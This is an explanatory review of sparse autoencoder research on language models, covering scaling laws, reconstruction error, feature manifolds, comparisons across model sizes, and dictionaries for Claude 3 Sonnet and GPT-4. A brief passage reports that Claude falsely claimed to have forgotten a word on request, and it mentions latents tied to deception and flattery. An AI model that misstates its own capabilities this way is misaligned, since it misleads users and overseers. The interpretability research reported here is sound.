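The reversals at k = 512 can all be explained by how close k is to 768, the number of dimensions in a GPT-2 small activation. When k gets close to that number, an autoencoder can do well by learning the few hundred directions along which activations vary most and using them on almost every token, much as principal component analysis does. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this from k = 256 onward, and at k = 512 extra width also reduced the error much less.

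In these tests, more latents usually helped. A higher k improved coverage and made effects more concentrated, but it made the latents harder to describe. The sparsity level with the lowest reconstruction error is therefore not the best for every purpose.

### What remains in the error

The floor in the scaling laws surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct everything. They suggested that activations contain a mixture of components, some with much less structure than others, with random noise as the extreme case. When they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents with an exponent of −0.26 and about 34 million times as many with −0.04, so the error from a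 noisy component would look like a floor over any practical range of widths.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error directly. For each token, they subtracted the reconstruction from the activation x to get an error vector e. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts this error from the original activation, so that

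e = Bx + remainder

They called Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

The small autoencoder from the first section, with latents pointing right, up, left and down, shows why this split is informative. Without the "up" and "down" latents, it would reconstruct (3, 1) as (3, 0) and (2, 5) as (2, 0). The error would always be the vertical part of the activation, which a matrix can compute exactly. Missing features should therefore mainly cause linear error.

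Now suppose the autoencoder has all four latents but can use only one at a time. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1), and (1, 3) as (0, 3), leaving an error of (1, 0). The error is whichever coordinate is smaller, and no single matrix can compute this error for every activation. Such errors have a nonlinear part even though the dictionary isn't missing any latents.

Engels and colleagues applied this analysis to published autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used about 247,000 activations, fitting B on 150,000 and testing it on the rest. B explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder. It explained less for wider autoencoders, as expected if they miss fewer features.

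In the middle layers of both Gemma models, increasing the width by orders of magnitude reduced only the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, as long as the number of active latents stayed about the same. In earlier and later layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although Engels and colleagues had too few autoencoders for those layers to be sure. They also found that larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

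When Engels and colleagues extended the trend for a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the total error leveled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even at very large widths. These autoencoders seem to hardly learn some parts of the activation, even though those parts are simple enough for a matrix to compute.

### Is the nonlinear error just noise?

The nonlinear error contains information that the subject model uses, so losing it harms the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

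The nonlinear error also seems to contain fewer features that autoencoders can find. Engels and colleagues took an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model explained them and predicted when they would activate. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and an autoencoder could still find some structure in the nonlinear error.

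A poor encoder might be the cause, since it has to select the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects latents one by one for each activation. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The result is consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, where a better encoder couldn't make up for a poor dictionary.

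Raising the number of active latents did reduce the nonlinear error, so the sparsity limit may cause part of it, as in the example with one active latent. The joint scaling law fits this explanation, since its floor falls as k rises but doesn't depend on n. However, the floor falls only from 0.199 to 0.167 between k = 32 and k = 256, so most of it probably has another cause.

### Extra latents on curved features

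Another possibility is that some features aren't single directions. A property such as the day of the week could be stored as a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circle takes up two dimensions, and an autoencoder can approximate it with many latents that each respond to a short stretch. Every additional latent makes the approximation a little more accurate without adding a new feature.

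Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would become a serious problem. (A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface.) They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and has nᵢ latents, the average loss is then

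loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it is present, and N is the total number of latents. Training then amounts to deciding how to divide the N latents among the features.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best autoencoder with N latents then gives one to each of the N most common features, and widening it always adds new features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so frequencies fall off faster when α is larger. The loss from the missing features then falls as N^(−α), which reproduces the power laws that researchers observe.

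For a curved feature, the loss might instead keep falling as n^(−β). If such a feature is present on 10% of tokens, β is 0.25 and the feature already has 100 latents, one more latent would reduce its loss by about 0.0008 and the average loss by about 0.00008. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a new latent for a simple feature would lower the average loss by that feature's frequency. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss more by adding a latent to the curved feature than by learning a simple feature that appears less often than about once in 13,000 tokens.

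How fast the number of features found grows with N depends on whether α or β is larger. If all features are curved in the same way, the best number of latents for feature i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). When α is smaller than β, the most common features' share of the latents shrinks as N grows, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When α is larger than β, the most common features keep a fixed share however large N becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, 100 times as many latents would find only about 29 times as many features.

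A single curved feature can cause this problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the curved one.

It is hard to tell from the scaling laws whether this happens in practice. The loss follows a clean power law either way, falling as N^(−α) if α is smaller and as N^(−β) if β is smaller. The smooth curves for GPT-4 could therefore come from an autoencoder that keeps finding new features or from one that uses most of its additional latents for a few features it had already found.

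Michaud and colleagues also trained ReLU autoencoders on artificial curved features. On a circle of fixed size, the loss kept falling gradually as they added dozens of latents, and on some higher-dimensional shapes it kept falling for many thousands. But when the distance from the center also varied, as it would if a feature could be weakly or strongly present, the autoencoders didn't cover the shape in small pieces, and additional latents soon stopped helping. They consider this arguably their most important observation, because curved features may cause little trouble if real ones vary in strength.

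They leave the question open for real autoencoders, since nobody knows how common the true features are or what shapes they have. Some evidence about α is encouraging. Michaud and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, and that these frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If all features followed this law, α would be close to 0, and β could hardly be smaller than α. But the evidence comes from concepts that researchers could name and count, and the rarest features may be distributed differently.

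A more direct check is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction, since many latents on one low-dimensional shape should be close neighbors. Michaud and colleagues measured how close each latent was to its nearest neighbor in autoencoders for language and vision models. The results differed somewhat between the two kinds of model but didn't settle whether either kind of autoencoder wastes latents this way.

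## Does the task get harder when the model is larger?

With a fixed number of active latents, sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of larger models less accurately. The most direct test found this in 2024, and a smaller comparison in 2026 suggests the same. These results don't show that larger models are harder to understand, because both comparisons measured only reconstruction, and fixing the number of active latents may put larger models at a disadvantage.

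### The test on GPT-4's family

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of different widths on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Each autoencoder had 32 active latents per token and was trained on a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Larger subject models required more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder got wider.

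This is a good design because the models differ mainly in size. Comparing GPT-2 small with GPT-4 would mix the effect of size with the effects of different training data and methods. The result fits the argument that larger models represent more concepts, many of them rare. The longer activation vectors of larger models should also reduce interference between features, but any such benefit was too small to offset the other changes.

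OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of these models, so we can't tell whether a model with ten times as many parameters needs twice as many latents or fifty times as many. Outside researchers can't repeat the test because they don't have the models.

### What a worse exponent costs

Because the power law has a worse exponent for larger models, how many times more latents a larger model needs than a smaller one grows as the target error falls. If only the constant in front of the power law had changed, that multiple would be the same at every level of error.

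Suppose the reducible error falls as n^(−0.16) for a smaller model and as n^(−0.12) for a larger one, and that two autoencoders of equal width, one for each model, start with the same reducible error. These exponents are invented, although 0.16 is close to the value for GPT-4 at this sparsity level.

| Target for the reducible error | Increase in latents, exponent 0.16 | Increase in latents, exponent 0.12 |
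|---|---|---|
| Half | 76 times | 320 times |
| A quarter | 5,800 times | 104,000 times |

The larger model needs about 4 times as many latents as the smaller one to halve the error, and about 18 times as many to quarter it.

The difference in training compute is even larger, because wider autoencoders also need more data. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token also grows with n, so total training compute grows roughly as n^1.65. Halving the reducible error would then take about 1,300 times the compute with an exponent of 0.16 and about 14,000 times with an exponent of 0.12. Each latent also takes more compute on a larger model, because its direction has more coordinates.

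On GPT-2 small, the number of tokens grew slightly more slowly, as n^0.6. This may be another sign that larger models take more compute to decompose, but the two models differ in much more than size.

### Are 32 active latents enough?

A larger model may use more features on each token. If one model typically uses 30 and another uses 60, an autoencoder limited to 32 per token could cover nearly all of the features in the first but only about half in the second. Its error would be higher on the second model even if every feature were just as easy to learn.

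The exponent would probably get worse too. In the joint law for GPT-4, halving k from 64 to 32 lowers the exponent from 0.192 to 0.163. Doubling the number of features a model uses per token could have about the same effect as halving k. The worse exponent might therefore mean that larger models have more features in each activation, rather than that their features are harder to find. Nobody has counted the features, so this explanation is a guess.

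Activations with more dimensions would also raise the error at a fixed k even if they contained no features. Suppose an activation is pure random noise and we choose the best match from 131,072 random directions. That direction accounts for at most about 3% of the activation's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 0.2% in 12,288 dimensions. Real activations have far more structure than noise, so the effect on them should be smaller, but some of the increase in error could come from the number of dimensions alone. One could check this by training autoencoders on artificial noise with the same number of dimensions and the same variances as each model's activations.

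Fixing k still makes sense because reading 32 latents takes a person about the same effort whatever the size of the model. But Gao and colleagues' result implies that an explanation of this length leaves out more of a larger model's activation, which is a drawback even if the larger model's features are just as clear.

A fairer test of difficulty would vary both n and k for every subject model and fit a joint scaling law to each. We could then see how quickly k has to grow to keep the error constant. If doubling k were enough to restore a larger model's exponent, the number of features per token would be the likely cause. If the error stayed high at every k small enough to interpret, we should suspect rare features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, or structure that a few directions can't represent.

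The choice of width raises a similar problem, because an autoencoder with 16,384 latents has 7.1 latents per dimension on Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models, but 4.6 on Gemma 2 9B. A study that fitted the error over a range of widths could compare the models both at equal width and at equal latents per dimension. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that comparisons between autoencoders should use the same average sparsity, data and procedure for inserting the reconstruction into the model.

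### How much depends on the layer?

Gao and colleagues compared their models at one relative depth. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found that the exponent varies widely between layers of the same model. They analyzed 844 published autoencoders covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they fitted a law in n and k without a floor and calculated the exponent at k = 50.

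In both models, the exponent started high, fell to a low in the middle layers, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through before falling again. At three layers of the 2B model studied more closely, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, a larger difference than the one between the two models in the illustration above. If the peak comes slightly earlier or later in larger models, a comparison at exactly five-sixths could show a worse exponent even if the models are equally hard to reconstruct overall.

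When Zaher and colleagues added a floor to the law for the same three layers, the exponents were nearly identical, at 0.38 to 0.40. Almost all of the apparent difference between the layers came from their floors.

Suppose a wider autoencoder halves the reducible error from 0.2 to 0.1. If there is also a floor of 0.2 that widening cannot reduce, the total error falls only from 0.4 to 0.3, and a fit that ignores the floor gives an exponent less than half the true one.

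Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the shape of the activations. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary within a small neighborhood, and curvature, how quickly the set of activations bends away from a flat surface. In the Gemma models, these two properties are too closely correlated to separate their effects, so they trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently. For all but the lowest-dimensional shapes, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error remaining at the largest width, explaining 51% of its variation, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension.

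This suggests a possible cause for Gao and colleagues' result. If activations in larger models vary in more independent ways, the exponent should get worse, and if they are more curved, the floor should rise. Testing this would require measuring a series of models that differ only in size.

For the two Gemma models, size seems to have little effect on the exponent beyond its effect on these shapes. Zaher and colleagues fitted the relationship between curvature and the exponent on the 2B model alone, and this fit explained 92% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 9B model. The prediction used the 2B model's average exponent as its baseline, so it would have done badly if the 9B model had systematically lower exponents at the same curvature. But the 9B model has only about four times as many parameters, and a larger gap in size might matter.

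### Comparisons since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated Gao and colleagues' test by fitting a scaling law as a function of the subject model's size. Some papers use "model size" to mean the size of the autoencoder. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the joint law to cases where one keeps only some of the latents, but its N is the autoencoder's width.

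The closest comparison comes from a study by Koriagin and colleagues on reusing stored activations. To check that their conclusions held for other models, they trained TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, three open models from Alibaba. They used layers near the middle of each model and 1.28 billion training tokens. The best autoencoder for the 1.7B model explained 79.6% of the variance, and the best for the 8B model explained 74.3%, so the normalized error was about 26% higher for the larger model (0.257 versus 0.204).

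Undertraining probably doesn't explain this. On Llama-3.1 8B, which is similar in size to Qwen3-8B, doubling the training tokens from 640 million to 1.28 billion raised the explained variance of an autoencoder of this width by only 0.1 percentage points, while increasing the width from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents raised it by 3.9 points. If Qwen3-8B responds similarly, its autoencoder would need more than four times as many latents to match the one for the 1.7B model.

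The comparison is still weak evidence for a general trend. Koriagin and colleagues trained one autoencoder per setting and didn't estimate how much the results vary between runs. The difference between model families is also as large as the difference between sizes. On a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an autoencoder of the same width explained 68.1% of the variance, 6.2 points less than on Qwen3-8B. The Llama autoencoder used BatchTopK rather than TopK, but the two gave almost the same result on that layer. We would therefore learn very little about the effect of size by comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another.

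The Gemma results are harder to interpret. GPT-4's exponent of 0.181 comes from a law with a floor. Without a floor, the exponents for the 2B and 9B Gemma models five-sixths of the way through the network were both within about 0.03 of that value, which would suggest that the exponent hardly depends on size. With a floor, the exponents for the three layers of Gemma 2 2B were about twice GPT-4's, which would fit the claim that larger models have worse exponents. Neither comparison is reliable, because the models come from different families and the autoencoders had different designs and training schedules.

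| | GPT-4 family | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Gao and colleagues | Koriagin and colleagues | Zaher and colleagues |
| Subject models | Undisclosed sizes | 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 2B and 9B |
| Layer | Five-sixths of the way through | Near the middle | All layers |
| Width | Varied | About 32,000 | At least 16,000 and 65,000 (2B), or 16,000 and 128,000 (9B) |
| Active latents | 32 | Probably 32, as in their other TopK runs | 50 |
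| Result for larger models | More latents for the same error, and a worse exponent | Error of 0.257 for 8B, against 0.204 for 1.7B | Similar exponents at five-sixths depth |

### Downstream loss and clarity

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) plots the increase in downstream loss for Gemma 2 2B and 9B against the average number of active latents, which allows a comparison at equal sparsity.

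The same increase in loss is a bigger setback for a larger model, because larger models start with a lower loss and each further improvement takes more compute. Suppose that the reducible part of a language model's loss is proportional to its training compute to the power −0.05. If a smaller model has a reducible loss of 1.0 and using the autoencoder's reconstruction adds 0.1, the result is as good as a model trained with 15% of the compute. If a larger model has a reducible loss of 0.5 and the reconstruction also adds 0.1, the result is only as good as a model trained with 3% of the compute. Raw increases in loss can therefore make autoencoders for large models look better than they are.

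There is even less evidence on whether individual latents become clearer in larger models. Koriagin and colleagues ran automated interpretability tests on Llama-3.1 8B but not on the three Qwen3 models. The inconsistent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 don't support Olah's conjecture that concepts become crisper, but they don't refute it either, because a poorly trained autoencoder could produce mixed latents from clear concepts.

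A useful comparison of clarity across model sizes would have the same explainer model describe random latents from each subject model, matched by how often they activate. Otherwise, a difference in scores could reflect how rare the latents are, since rarer latents are often more specific. The comparison would also need a control, such as the same test on randomly initialized models of the same sizes, because scores can come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

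### What published autoencoders could settle

Researchers could answer part of the question without training new autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues published more than 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma 2, counting each sparsity level separately. Their residual-stream autoencoders for the middle of the 2B and 9B models come in the same seven widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. For the 27B model, they trained only one width, about 131,000 latents.

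| Subject model | Layer | Relative depth | Widths available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 0.46 | Seven, from 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | The same seven |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 0.48 | 131,000 |

The autoencoders with 131,000 latents allow the cleanest comparison. Lieberum and colleagues trained all of them on 8 billion tokens, so one could interpolate between sparsity levels to compare errors across three model sizes at the same width, number of active latents and amount of training. The seven widths would also allow separate estimates of the exponent and the floor for the 2B and 9B models. Two model sizes can't establish a scaling law, though, because a power law fits any two points exactly.

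The widest autoencoders, with 1 million latents, may be undertrained. They were trained on 16 billion tokens, but Zaher and colleagues calculate that they would need about 60 billion to be as well trained as the narrowest ones, if Gao and colleagues' rule for GPT-4 applies. Undertraining raises the error at the largest widths, which can look like a floor on the error. If autoencoders for larger subject models also need more tokens, undertraining would make those models seem harder to decompose than they are.

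*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a later collection, covers a much wider range of model sizes. It provides autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Researchers could fit a trend across these five sizes, which span a hundredfold range, by comparing autoencoders at matched widths, relative depths and sparsity levels.

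The smaller Gemma 3 models could also be used to measure how much reconstructions damage the larger ones. One could insert reconstructions into the 27B model and check whether it then predicts text about as well as the intact 12B model, the 4B model or something weaker. The result would be easier to compare than an increase in loss, although the models may not have been trained identically.

Other open collections are less suitable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which would allow a similar comparison within another family. But transcoders predict an MLP's output, so their errors aren't comparable with those of autoencoders on the residual stream. For Llama, the paper lists ordinary transcoders for an 8B model and cross-layer transcoders for a 1B model. Because these are different designs, a comparison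 couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of method.

Published autoencoders can't fully replace a new experiment, because their makers chose the widths and training schedules for other purposes. Training a matched series of autoencoders from scratch would be expensive. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Koriagin and colleagues' method of replaying activations could reduce the storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Google DeepMind, which made both Gemma collections, is perhaps the best placed to run such an experiment on open models, but its team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

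## What did sparse autoencoders find and miss in production models?

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each described very wide sparse autoencoders for a model already in public use. Both found latents for specific and often abstract concepts, so the method works on large models to some extent. But Anthropic's dictionaries had no latents for many parts of the model's knowledge, and OpenAI's reconstructions made GPT-4 considerably worse at predicting text.

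### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained ReLU autoencoders, with an L1 penalty, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. These are bounds that all three dictionaries met, so they don't show how much the extra latents improved the reconstruction.

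The share of dead latents rose with dictionary width, from about 2% in the narrowest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, which had only about 12 million live latents. The widest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Some of the "dead" latents may just have been rarely active, since Templeton and colleagues checked for activity on a sample of only 10 million tokens.

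### What individual latents respond to

Templeton and colleagues argued that a latent represents a concept by trying to show that the concept is present when the latent is active, and that changing the latent's value changes the model's output in a way that matches the concept.

The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the concept cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations consistently fit the description. Some weaker ones occurred for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

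The latent responds to the bridge in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of all. It also responded to a picture of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Some latents respond to almost any image, so they discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, and the bridge latent ranked first among the rest.

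They also tried steering, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. When they fixed the bridge latent at 10 times its highest observed value, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction represents the bridge to the later layers. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the latent, because ordinary text never produces such extreme values.

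A second latent responds to errors in computer code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to functions that received invalid input. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model correct code and set the latent to three times its maximum, the model produced a made-up error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the latent to a large negative value, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. In one variant of the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on small details of the prompt.

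A third latent tracks functions that add numbers. It was active on a function's name when the function added, but inactive when a function with the same name multiplied. It was also active on a function that did no addition itself but called another function that did. When this latent was set to five times its maximum activation, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with the explanation that the function adds its inputs. A simple word detector couldn't produce these results, because the code around the function's name determines whether the latent is active.

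### How typical are these examples?

Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge latent partly because it was easy to interpret. To reduce this selection bias, they also used Claude 3 Opus to compute automated explanation scores for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Most latents they sampled from the 1-million-latent dictionary also didn't closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

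These tests provide little information about sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present. A latent could fail to activate on half of all mentions of a concept and still get perfect ratings on the passages that do activate it. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because they would need an unbiased sample of text about each concept. Anyone who wanted to use a latent as an alarm would need to know how often it misses its concept.

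The most active latents are also not always the ones that most affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how much each change lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps toward the answer. But the Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

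Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that in those cases the model does the relevant computation before or after the middle layer.

They also found latents related to deception, bias, flattery and biological weapons. In one experiment, they told the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have forgotten. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Nobody had predicted that this latent would be involved, and they see such discoveries as an advantage over methods that start from a list of known concepts. They caution that a model can have a latent for lying without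 being dishonest, and that they hadn't shown any of these latents to be useful for safety.

### Which concepts had no latent

To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt that ended with a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. The explanation "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely passed, while "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not.

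Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then checked whether the autoencoders had latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single, fairly unambiguous word could express, and counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. In all four categories, common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

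The number of live latents, N, predicted the frequency cutoff well. A concept that appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens had an even chance of having its own latent. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided when the frequencies were rescaled by N.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent for concepts slightly rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
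| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

According to this rule, dead latents reduce coverage. If only 2% of the latents in the widest dictionary had been dead, it should have reached concepts that appear about once in 33 million tokens. The rule also implies that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to reach a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

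This matches the theoretical expectation that the rarest concepts go missing first, but it doesn't fully explain why. The autoencoders' training data closely resembled Claude's, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the autoencoder saw too few examples of it or because Claude represents it only weakly. One could separate these explanations by training an autoencoder on text in which a few rare concepts appear much more often than they did in the subject model's training data.

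The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The test may also have missed some latents, because it looked only at the five most active ones and relied on the model's explanations. A latent for one borough could be missed if the explanation said it responded to London suburbs in general. More importantly, the test covered names of things, which are easy to list and count, and coverage of abstract concepts such as sarcasm could be better or worse.

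Wider dictionaries used some of their additional latents to represent concepts that narrower ones already had, but more specifically, and others to represent new concepts. The narrowest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, while the middle one had two and the widest had eleven, each more specific. In the same region of activation space, the wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the narrowest had nothing similar.

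### The autoencoder for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their widest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million live. The widest dictionary for Claude had fewer live latents, although it had about twice as many in total.

Two changes to the training procedure kept so many latents alive. Each latent started with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so it responded to the kind of activation it helped reconstruct. Gao and colleagues also added a second term to the loss. They had several hundred dead latents reconstruct the part of the activation that the autoencoder had missed, and penalized the remaining error. This let training adjust latents that would otherwise never change, and it added only about 10% to the training compute.

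The latents that Gao and colleagues noticed in GPT-4 tended to be more complex than those in GPT-2 small. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical subjects such as algebraic rings. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, gives the example of a latent that responds to descriptions of things, especially people, as flawed.

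However, Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic." OpenAI adds that many latents activated with no clear pattern, and others also activated on text unrelated to their usual concept. The company also says it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

This is consistent with Anthropic's results, since the latents in Claude also became less specific at weaker activations. The comparison with GPT-2 small is more worrying for scaling, because Gao and colleagues thought that most latents in their GPT-2 small autoencoders were interpretable even on random activations. If that impression is right, the latents were harder to interpret in the larger model. But the researchers didn't measure the difference systematically, and they lacked the compute to finish training the widest GPT-4 autoencoder.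 They thought that more latents, more training tokens and better techniques might solve the problem.

OpenAI also published less evidence about the effects of GPT-4's latents than Anthropic did about Claude's. It reduced swearing in GPT-2 small by setting a profanity latent to negative values. For GPT-4, it said only that it planned to test whether the latents could help monitor and steer its most advanced models.

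### Why 98.2% can mean 10% of the compute

Gao and colleagues' two measures of how well GPT-4 predicts text from the reconstructions seem to disagree. A score of 98.2% looks almost perfect, but the result is only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score is

score = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, Lᵣ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 98.2% means that the reconstruction does 1.8% as much damage as the zeros. Since zeros do so much damage, even 1.8% of it can be a lot.

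OpenAI hasn't published these losses, so the numbers here are invented to show how the two results can fit together. Suppose that GPT-4's normal loss is 2 and that replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 10. The autoencoder's reconstruction then adds 1.8% of the difference of 8, or 0.144. Suppose also that 1.2 of the normal loss is reducible, and that this part is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Adding 0.144 raises the reducible loss by 12%, the same increase as training the model with a tenth of the compute. The table applies the same assumptions to other scores.

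| Score | Added loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.004% |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.3% |
| 98.2% | 0.144 | 10% |
| 99.5% | 0.04 | about 50% |

Under these assumptions, scores of 90% and 99.5% correspond to shares of compute that differ by a factor of about 14,000. A model trained with a tenth of the compute learns far more than a tenth as much, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured 10% of what GPT-4 learned. The figure also doesn't show which abilities suffered. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so a reconstruction could preserve common patterns well and still ruin performance on rare or difficult material.

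Templeton and colleagues don't report a downstream loss for Claude in their main results, so we can't tell which company's dictionary preserved more of its model's abilities.

### Open models with 70 billion parameters or more

Outside researchers can directly examine sparse autoencoders for open models. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, December 2024) presented an autoencoder for one of Meta's largest open models at the time. Their company, Goodfire, later released it for download along with one for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire reports that the 70B autoencoder takes activations from layer 50 and has an average of 121 active latents per token.

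The training data came from conversations between people and chatbots. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Goodfire's earlier tests of several kinds of data on a smaller model. Latents from web text were interesting but less useful for chat, perhaps because some important latents are active on the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Adding more varied data produced a wider range of latents, but more of them were dead and they seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire suspected that each latent had received too little training. Templeton and colleagues had more success with text that contained no conversations with chatbots, but they trained their dictionaries for a different purpose on a different model, so it is hard to say how much the data matter.

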